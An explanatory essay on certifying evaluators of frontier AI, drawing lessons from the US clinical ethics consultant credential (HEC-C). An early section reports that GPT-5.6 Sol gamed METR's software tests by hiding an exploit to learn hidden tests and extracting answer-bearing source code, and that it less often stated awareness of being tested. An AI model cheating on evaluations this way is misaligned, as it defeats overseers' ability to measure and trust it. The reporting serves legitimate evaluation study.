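# Certifying the evaluators of frontier AI: benefits, capture, and the risk of fixing one view of safety

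## What evaluators of frontier AI do, and what certifying them could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The few companies that build these systems also do most of the work of judging whether they are safe to release, though outside evaluators now do some of it. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or examines its developer's practices, and reports on the risks. Demand for evaluators is growing. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. US states have also begun to write audits into law.

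Evaluators of frontier AI currently need no licence and sit no examination. In practice, anyone to whom a developer gives access can do the work. Several bodies want to certify, register or license evaluators, which raises the questions of who may judge whether a frontier system is safe and who chooses those judges. Choosing them is difficult because evaluators still disagree about how to do the work, and whoever sets the entry test will have to take a side in some of those disagreements.

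### One engagement

In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published the results of its pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI gave METR access through an API, which lets outside software send text to the model and receive its answers. METR could query the final version and a "railfree" version, which seems to mean one with its guardrails off. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The documents METR (2026) listed were a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software and OpenAI's updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

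METR then ran the model on its standard suite of software tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon". This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The measurement went badly because the model kept exploiting faults in the test environment. In one task, it hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

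So METR had to decide how to score a cheating run. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts the suite, and METR regarded none of the figures as reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In its written conclusion, METR took comfort instead from OpenAI having detected and reported the cheating itself, which suggested that the company could catch worse misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also reported a finding from Apollo Research, another group with early access, that may complicate this reassurance. The model stated far less often than its predecessor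 that it knew it was being tested.

METR did all this under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

Terms vary between engagements. In September 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR used five tasks to address the claims that the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and that AI had already done so during the model's development. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR stated that it had not checked the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessed the model's alignment (roughly, whether its goals are the ones its developers intended). For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, METR (2026) also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with researchers, and Anthropic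 could again edit the text.

Other evaluators have had less time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute got under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper separates three things that a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators often have only "black-box" access, so they can send queries and read outputs but cannot see the model's internal workings. Certifying an evaluator would not by itself change any of this, and even a very competent evaluator with four days and black-box access will still miss things.

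### Capabilities, safeguards and company practices

The work on GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly capability testing, which is meant to find out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes the usual methods. Evaluators run automated question sets. They give the model tools and have it carry out long tasks as an agent. They have specialists probe it by hand, which is known as red teaming. They also run "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute estimated that a light automated round would take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and a full round with expert red teaming would take several weeks.

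Testing safeguards is a different job from testing capabilities. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer puts around a model to stop people misusing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, a developer usually adds protections after a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and then checks whether they hold. An outside tester can try to get round them as an attacker would. Capability testers generally want safeguards off, since they can hide what the model could do, while safeguard testers need them on, as a user would meet them. It isn't obvious that one examination could cover both skills.

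An audit examines a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and ends in a written conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do harm even when only its developer uses it, and because testing a model's answers reveals little about whether someone could steal it. The risks they list include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. They also propose four levels of assurance, from level one, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to level four, where the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They put the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

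Part of auditing is reading arguments closely, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. The case relied on a small staff survey, and in summarising it Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, an error nobody could have found by running the model. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report to go on.

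METR went further between August and October 2026, when Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews. METR worked from internal records and conversations and did not try the unreleased models itself, according to the commentator Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence it found most informative.

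That study was more an estimate of a quantity than an audit. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is closer to an audit because METR held Anthropic to the company's own early warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk had been low and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Who the evaluators are

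METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical testing. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now pairs AIUC's certification with SOC 2 examinations, an established type of report on a company's controls. Schellman, a security assessment firm, has also moved into AI. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), concedes that technical evaluators know how models behave while assurance firms know controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

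These groups differ in how closely they are tied to the developers. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, distinguish first-, second- and third-party assessments. In a first-party assessment, a company assesses itself. In a second-party assessment, the outside assessor has a contract with the company. A third-party assessor has no contract with the company; a government might appoint one, for example. On a strict reading, METR's unpaid work under a non-disclosure agreement is second-party work. Most writers use "third party" more loosely, for any outside evaluator that is independent of the developer, but they disagree on whether an evaluator paid by the developer still counts.

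### Four forms of recognition

Certification is recognition that a person has met a standard of competence, usually after training and an examination. Accreditation is recognition by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. Registration puts a name on an official list, with or without a test of competence. Licensing legally restricts the work to approved people or organisations.

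| Form | What it attaches to | Does it exclude those without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A person; in common usage also a product or an organisation | No, though buyers may come to insist on it |
| Accreditation | An organisation, often for particular methods | Not unless a law or contract requires it |
| Registration | A person or an organisation | Only if the law bars unlisted evaluators |
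| Licensing | A person or an organisation | Yes |

Groves and colleagues point out that some occupations have legally protected titles, such as chartered surveyor. These can be intermediate cases, because a protected title can restrict who uses the name while leaving the work open to everyone.

The word "certification" also causes confusion because people use it for products. When the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for evaluations to serve as certification, it meant certifying that a system is safe. Certifying an evaluator is a smaller claim, since a certified evaluator could still report that a system is dangerous or that nobody can tell whether it is safe.

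Most current AI proposals concern organisations rather than individuals. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Groves and colleagues are a partial exception, as they recommend modular certificates for individual professionals. The closest precedent for certifying a field whose practitioners disagree about its methods is clinical ethics consultation. Clinical ethics consultants advise on hard decisions about patients' care, and their US credential, the HEC-C, goes to individuals.

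This difference limits the comparison. An examination tests what one person knows, so a candidate from a minority school has to answer alone, whereas an organisation can employ people from rival schools and let them argue. An accreditor can also check things an examination can't, such as who pays the organisation, who may edit its reports and whether it can keep a developer's secrets. Clinical ethics is therefore a good guide to what happens when somebody writes down a body of knowledge and examines people on it, but a much weaker guide to money and independence, for which financial auditing is probably the better precedent.

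### Capture and entrenchment

People who worry about certification often have two concerns. One is capture, which happens when people with a private interest in a standard or an overseer gain control of it. Suppose a committee of established audit firms writes the accreditation rules and requires every applicant to have completed ten audits of frontier developers. The committee's own firms would qualify, but a new university group would be excluded even if its tests were better.

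Entrenchment means that a contested view becomes hard to dislodge because rules, training and jobs depend on it. Suppose a committee writing an examination has to say how to score a model that cheats, and makes the defensible choice to count the run as a failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours, a figure that METR did not trust. Courses then teach the rule, evaluators build software around it and developers tie release decisions to the number. If researchers later find a better treatment, adopting it means retraining a profession and reopening the release policies. Rules on conflicts of interest would not have prevented this, because nobody in the example acted from self-interest.

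### The case for and the case against

One argument for certification is that readers need some reason to trust an evaluator whose evidence they cannot see. Readers of METR's study at Anthropic cannot check most of the key evidence, and METR acknowledged, in words that Brinsa quotes, that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since the details could help competitors or attackers. The White House agreement leaves open who counts as a qualified assessor, and Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Brundage and colleagues add that a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and that developers can shop around for a friendly auditor. Careless auditors can also undercut careful ones, and *I audit tech companies for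 a living* (2026), an opinion piece from the audit firm A-LIGN in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market protects those who do the work properly. A-LIGN and Schellman both stand to gain from such rules, but that does not make the argument wrong. Waiting does not keep the question open, because companies are already hiring auditors by whatever criteria they like. A modest certificate could establish that an evaluator can handle statistics, discloses conflicts of interest and states what the tests left out, without having to settle the deep disputes.

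Opponents reply that nobody can certify competence before the field agrees on what competence is. The Frontier Model Forum says that frontier capability evaluations have no technical standards, and that few organisations can do rigorous assessments. In a field that small, largely the same people will write the test and pass it. The author list of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, all of which might one day seek the accreditation it proposes (the paper notes that authorship does not imply an organisation's endorsement). Even if they act in good faith, people who trained together and worry about the same risks would tend to write a test that rewards their own view of safety. Evaluators who start from other risks or methods would have to learn the expected answers or lose the work. Some practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed already complain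 that standards often limit what assurance can examine. Buyers might be worse off too. A company or regulator that asks three evaluators about a model today may get three different answers, which at least fairly reflects the state of knowledge. If all three had passed the same test, they might well agree, and the buyer couldn't tell whether they agreed because of the evidence or because they had learned the same answers for the test.

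## How clinical ethics consultants came to be certified

Clinical ethics consultants in the United States have already argued about certification. They disagreed about how to do the work, and no law required them to agree, but their professional association, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), started a certification programme in 2018. The ASBH had first tried a quite different method, which judged consultants on cases they had handled.

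### What a consultant does, and why people wanted some assurance

Patients, families and hospital staff turn to an ethics consultant when they are unsure or disagree about a decision that depends on values. Suppose a man has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a stroke and cannot speak for himself. His doctors do not expect him to recover. His daughter wants the ventilator withdrawn because he would have hated living like this, while his son wants treatment to continue on religious grounds. A nurse asks for an ethics consultation.

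The consultant reads the medical record and asks the doctors how sure they are of the prognosis. She finds out whether the man left written instructions and which relative has legal authority to speak for him. She meets the son and daughter, brings everyone together, and tries to get them talking about what the man himself valued. Then she explains which options are ethically acceptable and writes a note in the record, perhaps recommending one of them. She cannot order anything, but her account of the options may well determine what is done.

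Clinical ethics consultants differ on whether they should make recommendations. A national survey by Ellen Fox, a physician and ethics consultant, and two colleagues found that 65% of consultants always made recommendations and 6% never did. Only 41% had received formal supervised training in ethics consultation, according to *Certification Now Possible for Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2018).

In 1983, 1% of US hospitals reported having an ethics committee, and by 1998 more than 90% had one, according to *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation*. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, contributed to this growth. In 1992 it began requiring hospitals to have some "mechanism" for ethical dilemmas in patients' care, but it did not specify who should run it. Paula Goodman-Crews, who co-directed a bioethics programme at the health system Kaiser Permanente, had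 been through dozens of Joint Commission inspections and could not remember an inspector ever asking about consultants' qualifications.

Joseph Fins, a former ASBH president who led much of the early work on assessment, argued in *Is individual qualified to perform clinical ethics consults?* (2014) that a standard would benefit patients. Without one, two patients in the same state, with the same condition and the same request, could get different outcomes from an ethics consultation. Fins thought hospitals under the same laws should handle the withdrawal of a ventilator the same way. The profession also had an interest in a standard. Fins believed it would help legitimise the specialty, which was still volunteer work in many hospitals, and other ASBH leaders expected it to bring more funding from hospitals.

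His argument gives a good reason to worry about variation, but it does not show that incompetence causes the variation. Two competent consultants could handle the son and daughter differently because they hold different views of what a consultation is for. A test would then make their work more alike only by teaching them both the same view.

### Judging consultants by their casework

The field's first written standard, the *Core Competencies* report, dates from 1998 and sets out the knowledge and skills a consultant needs. According to *Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network*, 21 scholars produced it over two years, holding six three-day meetings and taking comments on a draft from other bioethicists. ASBH formed in 1998 from a merger of three older societies. It agreed in 2006 to update the report, released a draft for comment in 2009 and published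 a second edition in 2011, which added standards for the consultation process, such as open access to the service and a systematic approach. The report is now in its third edition, which ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* describes as a shared benchmark for practice "across roles and settings".

Even with the report, a hospital could not tell which applicants had the competencies. In 2013 an ASBH task force led by Fins and Eric Kodish proposed an assessment called quality attestation. Candidates would first submit a portfolio. The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013) lists its contents as a CV, a summary of training, letters of evaluation, discussions of cases, and a summary of the candidate's own philosophy of clinical ethics. Candidates whose portfolios passed would then take an oral examination, partly about what they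 had submitted. The task force wanted to know whether a candidate could work independently, in a variety of settings and on a wide range of issues. Fins described the process as a proxy for the accredited training that doctors complete before their specialist examinations, since ethics consultation had no accredited programmes.

The statement of philosophy is the interesting part for a divided field because it let candidates explain their approach before anyone judged their cases. An article in Health Care Ethics USA supported the plan but argued that ethicists in Catholic health care would need a fuller, more specific portfolio.

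The task force ran a pilot with foundation money. *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics* (Fins, Kodish and colleagues, 2016) reported that the method was feasible and that scores for the 23 portfolios were spread reasonably widely. Assessors want a wide spread, provided that a second reader would give each portfolio roughly the same score.

Raters found it hard to agree on scores. In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magnus compared the pilot with a tool from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system. The VA tool scores consultations from their written records. Reliability between raters was only 43% on a four-point scale, but 74% when they chose between pass and no pass. If these figures are simple percentages of agreement, 74% is less impressive than it sounds,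 because two raters tossing coins would agree half the time.

The VA also found that training the raters improved their agreement, and the ASBH pilot had trained its raters inconsistently. So the pilot showed that portfolios need a good deal of preparation, not that they are bound to fail. Magnus also thought the task force may have been wrong to define who had passed, because people who had "failed" would be hard to recruit for the oral examination. Without them, nobody could check whether the same people would pass both the portfolio and the oral examination.

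### Why the portfolio gave way to an examination

Fins was satisfied that the pilot had proved the concept. He told Relias Media in February 2017, for its article *ASBH to Address Lack of National Standard for Ethics Consultation*, that reviewers had concurred and that the remaining problems were political and financial as well as methodological. By then ASBH had sent a survey to every known and potential ethics consultant in the country. One part was market research on whether enough of them wanted certification to sustain a voluntary programme. The other was a role delineation study, which asks practitioners what they do day to day and what knowledge they use.

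ASBH wanted a programme that it could defend in law and that would meet the criteria of the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), which accredits certification programmes in many occupations. Alexander Kon, then ASBH's president-elect, considered the role delineation study essential for meeting such standards. This would not obviously rule out a portfolio, but the study's list of tasks, each rated for importance and frequency, is easy to turn into an outline for a written test and much harder to turn into a way of grading case discussions.

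In 2017 ASBH created and funded a seven-member commission, including one public representative, to run the certification programme. In *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, commission members Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues (2020) defended the choice of multiple-choice questions, arguing that this format had proved the most valid, reliable and defensible. They thought richer formats made it difficult to test every candidate on the same content and grade the answers consistently. They had also looked at staged clinical encounters, in which an examiner watches the candidate at work, and found that raters did not agree consistently when using existing scales for ethics consultants. In-person assessment would have cost candidates much more in fees and travel, and the programme had to cover its costs from fees and ASBH's support.

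These are reasonable arguments, though most of them concern consistency and cost. A portfolio can show how a consultant handled a family like the one in the ventilator case, or at least how she described it afterwards, but the result depends partly on the reader's judgment. An examination removes that discretion, and everyone answers the same kinds of question. It can test whether she knows how the law ranks a patient's relatives as decision-makers, but not whether she could keep the son and daughter in the same room. Fins had conceded in 2014 that a written test on its own would be "like taking a written exam for surgery but never having operated".

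### How the HEC-C works

HEC-C stands for Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified. The commission began taking applications in June 2018, and 138 candidates sat the first examination that November, according to Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination*.

For the May 2021 sitting, candidates needed a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years, or about two hours a week. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) listed the fee as $450 for members and $650 for everyone else. Antommaria and colleagues explained that the commission had based the degree and experience requirements on the workforce survey. It asked for a bachelor's degree because that was the highest degree most respondents held. It set a modest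 number of hours and no minimum number of cases because about 75% of respondents spent a quarter of their time or less on consultation, and 58% did ten or fewer formal consultations a year. It also declined to define what counts as a consultation. Staff review every application and audit a random 10%.

The commission set the entry requirements to fit the people already doing the work. It had little else to base them on because, as its members admitted, there was little evidence linking consultants' degrees or experience to the quality of their consultations. It also wanted to avoid a standard that suited only large academic hospitals. A threshold chosen this way will exclude few current practitioners, regardless of how good they are.

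The examination lasts three hours and has 110 multiple-choice questions, ten of which are unscored trial questions. Some questions stand alone and others follow from a scenario. The outline has four domains, which the commission weighted by how important practitioners considered each one and how often it came up in their work.

| Domain | Share of the examination | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
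| Assessment | 32% | Gather the facts of the case; elicit the moral views of those involved |
| Analysis | 28% | Identify a range of ethically acceptable options; offer recommendations |
| Process | 27% | Facilitate formal meetings; document the consultation in the patient's record |
| Evaluation and quality improvement | 13% | Obtain feedback; look for patterns in repeated requests |

The domains contain 63 "knowledge statements", on topics such as organ donation, decision-making capacity and state law. Subject experts wrote the questions and had to support each answer from a standard work in the field. Some ethicists complained that the commission had not used a formal consensus process to choose its core references, and the commission conceded that it might improve on this. After each sitting, the testing company looks for questions that otherwise strong candidates got wrong. Experts then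 review each one and keep it, discard it as ambiguous or accept a second answer.

The commission sets the pass mark with a modified version of the Angoff method. A group of experts estimates, for each question, the probability that a "minimally competent" candidate would answer it correctly. The average of these probabilities, multiplied by the number of questions, gives the pass mark before a statistical adjustment for measurement error. If the experts' average were 0.7, for example, a candidate would need to answer about 70 of the 100 scored questions correctly. The procedure is standard and fairly transparent, but it depends on the experts agreeing on what a minimally competent consultant knows, and a candidate who fails cannot appeal against the pass mark.

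Most early candidates passed. Felicia Cohn, who chaired the commission, gave an early count of 209 people certified from 225 applications. Since some applicants may not have sat the examination, this implies a pass rate of about 93% or higher. The first candidates were mostly volunteers with experience, so the high pass rate could reflect either their ability or an easy test.

Certification lasts five years. Every route to renewal requires practice hours, another examination or both (Fox, *One Letter Apart*, 2026). The programme now has NCCA accreditation, which covers how an organisation builds and runs a certification but does not establish whether the exam's answers are right.

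### What the first candidates concluded

A team of working ethicists sat the first examination to support the effort and report on it honestly. In *What the HEC-C?* (2020), Horner, Childress and colleagues assessed the programme against its own goals after one year. Claire Horner summarised their view in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020). She thought the examination was a good first step that established "a minimum threshold of ethics knowledge", but that in its current form it could not show anything about a consultant's expertise or clinical skill, because it did not assess communication, efficiency or empathy. Her co-author Sophia Fantus added that it did not reflect hands-on experience with difficult cases or skill in mediating conflict.

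They worried most about hiring. Some job notices already required the HEC-C, and Horner thought this could be dangerous. She suspected that hiring officers would treat it like the licensing examinations of nurses or social workers and assume that anyone who held it was fit to practise. This was only a hypothesis, because nobody had yet studied how hospitals interpret the credential. Fantus earned the HEC-C near the end of a fellowship, just before looking for work, and found that some employers expected it and others cared little about it.

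Antommaria and colleagues, writing for the commission, largely agreed about what a pass means. They wrote that certification does not assure expertise in any profession and that hospitals should still interview applicants and take up references. They also promised to check that the programme's marketing did not overstate the credential. The handbook for the 2021 sitting still overstated it, claiming that the HEC-C "affirms an individual's role as an essential patient care provider". ASBH's current web page, *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, describes the credential as "affirming basic competence", although it also tells holders that they demonstrate an ability to resolve conflicts.

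Other critics objected that the examination favours one way of doing the work. In *Credentialing Exam is A Battle for Power and Soul of Bioethics*, Klugman wrote that the sample questions dismayed him, even though he had given the approved answer to 13 of the 15.

### Who took it up, and what changed

By June 2023, five years after applications opened, 779 people had earned the HEC-C, out of more than 27,000 ethics consultants in the United States. *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reported that ASBH had set up a task force to increase that number and learn why some long-standing consultants declined to apply. Fox counted 1,010 people in the HEC-C's public directory on 2 August 2026. Growth seems to have been slow, though the directory may not include everyone.

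Under 3% of consultants were certified in 2023, but that figure may make certification look less successful than it is. Many of the 27,000 consultants do only a few consultations a year alongside another job, and would have little reason to pay $650 for a credential. If those who hold it are mainly full-time ethicists at busy hospitals, they could handle much more than 3% of all consultations. Nobody seems to have measured that share.

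The task force surveyed 134 certification holders in late 2022. About half had an employer who paid some or all of the fees, and a quarter got time off to prepare for and take the examination. One in ten received a raise or a promotion after passing, and twenty-three reported that a supervisor had praised their certification in a performance review. These rewards are modest. The survey also covered only certified people, so it cannot show whether they fared better than uncertified colleagues.

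The credential may have had more effect on job notices. By 2023 some hospitals were listing "HEC-C preferred", and Chris Feudtner, the commission's chair, described health systems that were advertising ethics posts for the first time. He said some systems can't create a position until a credential exists for it. Feudtner was promoting the programme and gave no count of such posts, but his account is plausible. No law requires the HEC-C, but a young ethicist whose preferred employers all ask for it has to take the examination, even if she disagrees with the answers it treats as correct.

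Apparently no one has shown that certified consultants give better consultations. When the programme opened, Kon, by then ASBH's president, predicted that it would improve patient care and reduce moral distress. Research on ethics consultation is poorly suited to testing that prediction. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a 2022 review of 48 studies, found that the studies differed widely in what they measured and that few used validated tools. Some did not report what training or credentials the consultants had.

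A fair test of whether certification improves care would be difficult to run. Researchers could take written records from certified and uncertified consultants, remove the names and have trained raters score them. The VA's experience suggests that the raters would often disagree, at least on anything finer than pass or fail. The certified group would also include more people who care enough about the work to volunteer for an examination, so they might have scored better even without certification. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the HEC-C improves care, has no effect on it or makes it slightly worse.

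### A second credential with almost the same name

A voluntary credential doesn't prevent other organizations from offering similar ones. The American Institute of Health Care Professionals (AIHCP), a private provider of continuing education, now certifies people as a "Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant", with the initials HCEC-C. Fox, who holds the HEC-C, at first took these initials for a typing error. The two credentials are even easier to confuse because ASBH's own commission has HCEC in its name.

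The HCEC-C and the HEC-C have little else in common. AIHCP's *Health Care Ethics Consultant Certification* requires an education programme of at least 200 hours for the HCEC-C, and AIHCP sells a qualifying programme itself. Its *Health Care Ethics Consultant Continuing Education Program* lists five courses for $850 in total. Fox compared the public information on both credentials and found that the only assessments for the HCEC-C were open-book course examinations. She could identify no independent accreditation, no survey of practitioners on which the content was based and no initial requirement for practice hours. Holders can renew through continuing education without any practice. HEC-C candidates, by contrast, may study wherever they like and must then pass a separate examination.

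Fox had a stake in the comparison, but the differences she lists are public, so a hospital could check them. She offers weaker evidence that anyone has confused the two credentials. She reports no hospital that hired the wrong person, and AIHCP's opt-in directory listed one holder when the HEC-C's listed 1,010, even though AIHCP's credential had been available since at least 2024. So far candidates seem to have told the two apart without much trouble, but a hospital manager reading a CV or a family reading a consultant's profile has less reason to look closely.

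If confusion spread, nobody would have clear authority to stop it. States generally do not license ethics consultants, so no licensing board can step in. ASBH has registered trademarks for the name HEC-C, the credential's full title and the name of its commission, but Fox points out that many similar names would not infringe them and that litigation is slow and expensive. She expects that employers will mostly decide which credentials to accept, as hospitals commonly do with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) cards. That works only if employers know the field well enough to choose the right issuer, and employers with that knowledge have less need for a credential.

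## How an examination can favour one school of practice

Clinical ethics consultants in the United States learn their work in different ways. Klugman's *Certifying Clinical Ethics* names four methods: CASES, from the VA hospitals; ACES, from Loyola University Chicago; bioethics mediation, which Nancy Dubler developed in New York; and ASBH's own method, facilitation. The methods share many steps but also differ. Mediators, for example, try not to steer the parties, while the VA's consultants try to be proactive. Klugman, who had worked with ethics services at six hospitals, asked whether certification would mean choosing one method as the right one. He decided that it would after ASBH sent its members a link to 15 sample questions for the HEC-C examination.

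### The sample questions

One question asked for an effective mediation strategy to help a relative make decisions for a patient. Two of the four options mentioned "STADA" and the other two mentioned "CECP". Klugman, who had spent 20 years in bioethics, had never heard of either. He ruled out two options because they favoured the clinicians' point of view, which he thought examiners always treat as wrong. That left STADA, which he guessed might stand for "Sit down, tell me about Mama, admire, discuss, ask", and CECP, a "clinical ethics conversation process". He chose CECP because he found the talk of Mama sexist and condescending, but the approved answer was STADA.

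Klugman then searched the literature and found STADA only in descriptions of one institution's method of mediation, which a well-known ethicist in the New York area had described in a book. A colleague told him that CECP came from the same programme. The book is probably *Bioethics Mediation*, by Dubler and Carol Liebman, which ASBH's candidate handbook lists among the examination's core references. If so, any candidate could have learned the term from a listed book, and Klugman went too far when he concluded that only people from that programme would count as qualified. His narrower complaint, that the question tested whether candidates knew one school's name for a skill, holds up. A consultant who had never met the acronym might be very good at sitting down with a daughter and asking about her mother, and would still lose the mark.

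Other questions asked what a consultant should do first. Klugman objected that consultants take the steps in different orders, return to some and do others at the same time, so several answers could be right. He also disliked a question about which topic a consultant should not raise with the attending physician in a transplant case. The approved answer was how people at the hospital perceive the value of clinical ethics. Klugman, who is not a clinician, would have been more reluctant to question the physician's clinical judgement before hearing from other clinicians.

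The only other question he got wrong was about the legal difference between surrogate decision-making (someone else decides for the patient) and substituted judgement (that person tries to decide as the patient would have). In practice he would look this up or ask a lawyer on the consultation team, but the questions were all written for a consultant working alone. This objection seems weaker, because the handbook defines consultation as the work of "an individual or group", and an examination of individuals has to test what each of them knows without help. Someone who doesn't know the terms differ won't think to ask the lawyer. Still, if a school treats consultation as teamwork, this kind of examination doesn't test much of what its members are good at.

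### Whether such questions reached the real examination

Fifteen sample questions are weak evidence about an examination that has several confidential versions. In their 2020 defence of the programme, Antommaria and colleagues acknowledged complaints about questions in a "what would you do first" format. They called the format established and promised to act if such questions performed poorly, but they did not mention STADA. The complaints suggest that candidates had seen the format in the real examination, although some critics may have had only the samples in mind.

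Felicia Cohn, then the commission's chair, said in *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* that the content "is not based on any institution's process, course of study, or program". This fairly describes the outline, which came from a survey of practitioners. The examination could still include a STADA question, because question-writers had to support each answer from a standard work, and a standard work can belong to one school. In a survey after the examination, 70% of candidates said it had met their expectations and 29% found it harder than expected. Cohn did not break these figures down by where the candidates had trained, which is the comparison relevant to Klugman's charge.

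The commission's review of questions that strong candidates got wrong would probably catch a single STADA question, but it might miss a wider bias. If a fifth of the questions used one school's vocabulary, candidates from that school would tend to score higher overall and so count as strong. They would also tend to get those questions right, so the review would not flag them. The commission could compare pass rates across training programmes, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

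The public outline is better evidence than the samples, since the commission builds every version of the examination from it. Much of it is neutral between schools. It refers to "approaches" to moral reasoning, in the plural, and includes respect for diversity among the tasks. It also lists "offer recommendations" as a task, something a small minority of consultants never do. This doesn't fit well with Klugman's theory that the mediation school had taken over, because mediators try not to steer. The outline looks more like the field's common practice in 2017, though a few terms from particular schools probably came in through the reference list.

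Mediation is also less marginal than it appeared in STADA. Hibner, an ethics director at the Catholic Health Association, observed that the literature seemed to be moving towards facilitation grounded in mediation. A contribution to Health Care Ethics USA describes a consultation service with a different aim, helping clinicians turn their technical skill into professional care, and argues that this takes competencies that differ from ASBH's or are more specific. A consultant from that service could pass the HEC-C, but the examination would not test much of what the service considers important.

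### Is there anything to be an expert in?

Some critics would object to the examination even if every question were fair. The philosopher Engelhardt (2009), in *Credentialing Strategically Ambiguous and Heterogeneous Social Skills*, attacked credentials for ethics consultants nine years before the first sitting. He argued that expertise in ethics requires an agreed morality, which secular societies lack. Followers of Kant, for example, think some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, while utilitarians judge acts by the good that results. Engelhardt thought argument could not settle such disputes because the two sides start from different premises and accept different kinds of evidence.

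He did not think consensus could settle them either. Someone would have to say how much agreement, and among whom, is enough to establish a moral truth, and people would disagree about that too. He regarded appeals to consensus as politics presented as ethics. He added that ethics commissions reach agreement partly because whoever sets them up chooses members who already have enough in common.

According to Engelhardt, ethics consultants mostly give legal advice, mediate disputes and clarify what is at stake, and they rarely tell anyone what is right. He feared that a credential with "ethics" in its name would mislead families who wanted moral guidance. He thought it would also protect "orthodox" consultants from competitors and make it harder for the service to adapt, and he saw no hard evidence that the existing lack of order was seriously harming anyone.

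The main reply is that the examination tests knowledge and procedures that consultants share. A Kantian and a utilitarian can agree on how to assess whether a patient is able to make decisions, what state law requires and how to run a family meeting. Engelhardt's description of the job comes close to supporting this reply, since it includes law and mediation, which an examiner can test. He also asks for more certainty than most practical fields have. People who disagree about the foundations of morality can still agree that doctors should normally keep patients' secrets.

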